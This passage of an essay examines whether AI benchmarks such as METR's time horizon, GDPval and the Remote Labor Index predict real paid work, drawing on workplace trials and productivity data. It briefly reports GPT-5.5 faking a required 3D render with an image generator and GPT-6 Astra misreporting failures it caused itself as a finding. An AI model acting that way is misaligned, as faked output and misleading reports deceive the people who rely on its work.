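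The predictive result reversed when Zhu used decision trees instead of linear models, although the trees predicted less well overall. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones. So the result is a good reason to publish separate scores but weak evidence of a distinct ability for paid work. Zhu also never hid all four economic benchmarks at once, so the predictions for each could use scores from the other three. Like the ADeLe Team's predictions for new kinds of question, Zhu's predictions were of benchmark scores and included no workplace results.

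### METR's time horizon

Three other measures come closer to actual work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Its tasks cover skills used in research and software engineering, but they are not a random sample of what programmers do.

People attempt the tasks first, with a limit of eight hours and extra pay for speed or success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The calculation leaves out people who give up, which may make difficult tasks look shorter than they are.

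METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate at each task length. Suppose a model solves 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through these points crosses 50% success at four hours, so the model's time horizon is four hours. A person would need four hours for a task of that length, but the model might finish it in ten minutes. With an 80% success threshold, the same model's horizon is one hour.

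Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 50 minutes in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the long-run doubling time at 196.5 days, or about 3.6-fold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that recent growth has been about tenfold a year but expects it to slow down. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, which Opus 4.6 was halfway to reaching by February. The post warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses. METR acknowledges that the latest models fail relatively few of its tasks, which leaves little basis for measuring stronger models.

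The horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures. A five-hour horizon on METR's main measure would correspond to about three to eight minutes for visual computer use.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards.

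In GDPval, expert judges compare an AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that in February the judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and called 14% a tie. OpenAI did not give a GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis's version has newer results, but it uses an AI judge to compare models with one another, so it can't show how they compare with professionals.

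GDPval's main weakness is that each task comes with complete instructions and the necessary files. A real account manager may have to find out what the client wants, search through old emails and revise the quote after a phone call. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that workers will delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, but not that AI will take over whole jobs. They also found that about 5% of the public tasks concern a period that has since passed, so a model with web access could look up what happened.

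### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare the AI's result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

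The best rate at launch in 2025 was 2.5%. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which is about 38 of the 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Part of the rise since launch may come from a better harness, because the new runs allowed up to 24 hours per project and used a second AI agent to criticise the work until it improved. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is fairer, but Fable 5 costs more to run and had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8.

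The main weakness is the choice of projects. Evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening, so the index has a lot of multimedia work and provides little evidence about law or accounting. Like GDPval, it leaves out conversations in which a client changes the brief.

The center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match their verdicts on older models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a bathroom from its own 3D model, but it faked the picture with an image generator. An evaluator who opens the 3D file can see that the two do not match, but current AI struggles to operate 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI grading may be good enough for comparing models even when it overstates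 their performance.

The RLI results also show that METR's approach doesn't apply to all work. Models were no less successful on projects that take people longer. They could finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person a long time, but failed at shorter jobs such as transcribing music.

### Whether the same models lead

The models that lead on general indices mostly lead on work tasks too. The table compares Epoch AI's capability index with the nearest results on work. The mid-year index scores come from Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The staff tasks are Epoch AI's own work assignments. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) introduced GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

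| 2026 | Leaders on Epoch AI's index | Leaders on work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-year | Claude Fable 5 (161), GPT-5.5 Pro (159) | RLI: Claude Fable 5 (15.8%), Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) |
| September–October | GPT-6 Astra (166), Claude Fable 5.1 (164) | Staff tasks: both at 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | GDPx: GPT-6.2 Astra |

The index is less helpful for predicting how much work a model can do. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by only two points, but it completed two and a half times as many RLI projects as the standard GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its better harness but met only 65% of the requirements in Epoch AI's staff tasks. A narrow test can be misleading even about how models rank, since Kan and colleagues place GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

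### Results from workplaces

Epoch AI's tests of models on its staff's work are the clearest evidence that high benchmark scores overstate usefulness. Hong and colleagues gave the models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to coworkers. They stress that a score of 65% is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow.

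Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. The task is evidence that scores sometimes translate into useful work, and removing it lowered the models' average. Exams that keep only the questions AI fails have the same selection problem.

Some users report much more success. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used it heavily on practical tasks, called it a fully capable AI engineer that can train models and deploy and debug whole systems. These users were enthusiastic experts in a field where it is easy to check whether a program runs. Hong and colleagues also found that models did best on clearly defined work such as coding, so the two accounts are compatible. Both suggest that coding scores predict usefulness better than scores in fields that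 depend on judgement.

A better model may also add little to work that older models already do well. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but recommends it for long or difficult tasks.

Freelance market data are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Clients evidently think AI is worth paying for, but they are still hiring people to use it.

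### Productivity and the lag in adoption

If AI could do most jobs and firms used it widely, output per hour should rise sharply. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". He estimates that the AI boom has raised US GDP by about 0.6%, but that figure covers only spending on data centres and the effects of higher share prices, which would have raised GDP even if the AI were useless. Carollo, Crane and colleagues also find only small effects so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

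One reply is that adoption lags behind capability, as Furman himself argued in July. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reports that Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use AI. Most have not really adopted it. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Furman expects productivity to rise even if models stop improving, because people use only a small part of what current ones can do.

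Suppose all firms are the same size. One in ten masters AI and becomes 10% more productive, another one in ten becomes 5% less productive, and the rest do not change. Total productivity rises by only 0.5%, even though AI is very useful to the firms that have mastered it. Weak AI that raised every firm's productivity by 0.5% would produce the same total. National productivity figures therefore can't show whether benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Results from firms that already use AI well are better evidence.

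### Whether work is the right sample

These measures matter most to people who define AGI by the work it can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra probably marks the arrival of AGI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) objects that OpenAI's released results, which lack a GDPval score, do not show that Astra meets this definition.

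How AI compares with professionals depends heavily on the measure. GPT-5.2 Pro beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons, while Fable 5, a later model, fell short of them on five in six RLI projects. The charter also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs, hours or wages.

There is a strong argument for sampling tasks from real work rather than choosing them for difficulty. The sample represents a definite body of work, and its tasks can be weighted by hours or wages instead of by the benchmark builder's judgment. Success on it is also less likely to depend on the particular weaknesses of last year's models.

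In practice, the samples are less neutral. RLI was limited to work whose results people could judge by eye or ear, and experts invented GDPval's tasks. Language models were used to make the tasks harder in APEX-Agents, another benchmark of professional work, which brings back some of the distortion that sampling was meant to avoid. Kan and colleagues reject weighting by GDP and choose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That may suit buyers of expensive models, but it makes the set less representative of work.

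Paid work also leaves out abilities that few employers would pay for, such as learning an unfamiliar game in ten minutes, remembering a friend's worries or noticing that a toddler has gone quiet. Prices also change as AI improves. If AI makes translation almost free, translation will make up a smaller share of wages, so a sample weighted by wages will give less credit for being able to translate.

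Tasks sampled from work are therefore the better guide to whether AI can do paid work, which is one meaning of general capability. Unfamiliar games test efficient learning more directly, because a developer could prepare a system for GDPval by training it at great expense for each of the 44 occupations covered.

### What would settle the point

The best evidence would come from predictions that researchers register before a model is in use. Epoch AI's article from February is a small example. Its author tried AI on three of his own tasks and estimated the chance that it would do each to his satisfaction by the end of 2026: 10% for copying an interactive website, 5% for writing a publishable article and 10% for posting an article online. He relied on his own judgement, but researchers could derive similar forecasts from benchmark scores.

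Suppose 20 firms that already use AI heavily take part in a test, so that slow adoption can't explain a poor result. Each firm picks ten jobs at random from the previous month's work. Before a new model's release, researchers publish three forecasts of how many of its 200 results managers will accept, one based on the model's release date, one on its score on a general index and one on its score on a work benchmark. The managers then judge the model's work alongside employees' work without knowing which is which. If the forecasts are 100 from the release date, 120 from the general index and 70 from the work benchmark, and managers accept 76, the work benchmark forecast is the most accurate.

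One model could produce that result by luck, so researchers would need to repeat the trial with perhaps ten models. They could also include firms whose procedures are unlike anything in the benchmarks. If scores on unfamiliar games predicted success at those firms better than GDPval scores did, that would be strong evidence that such games measure an ability that matters at work.
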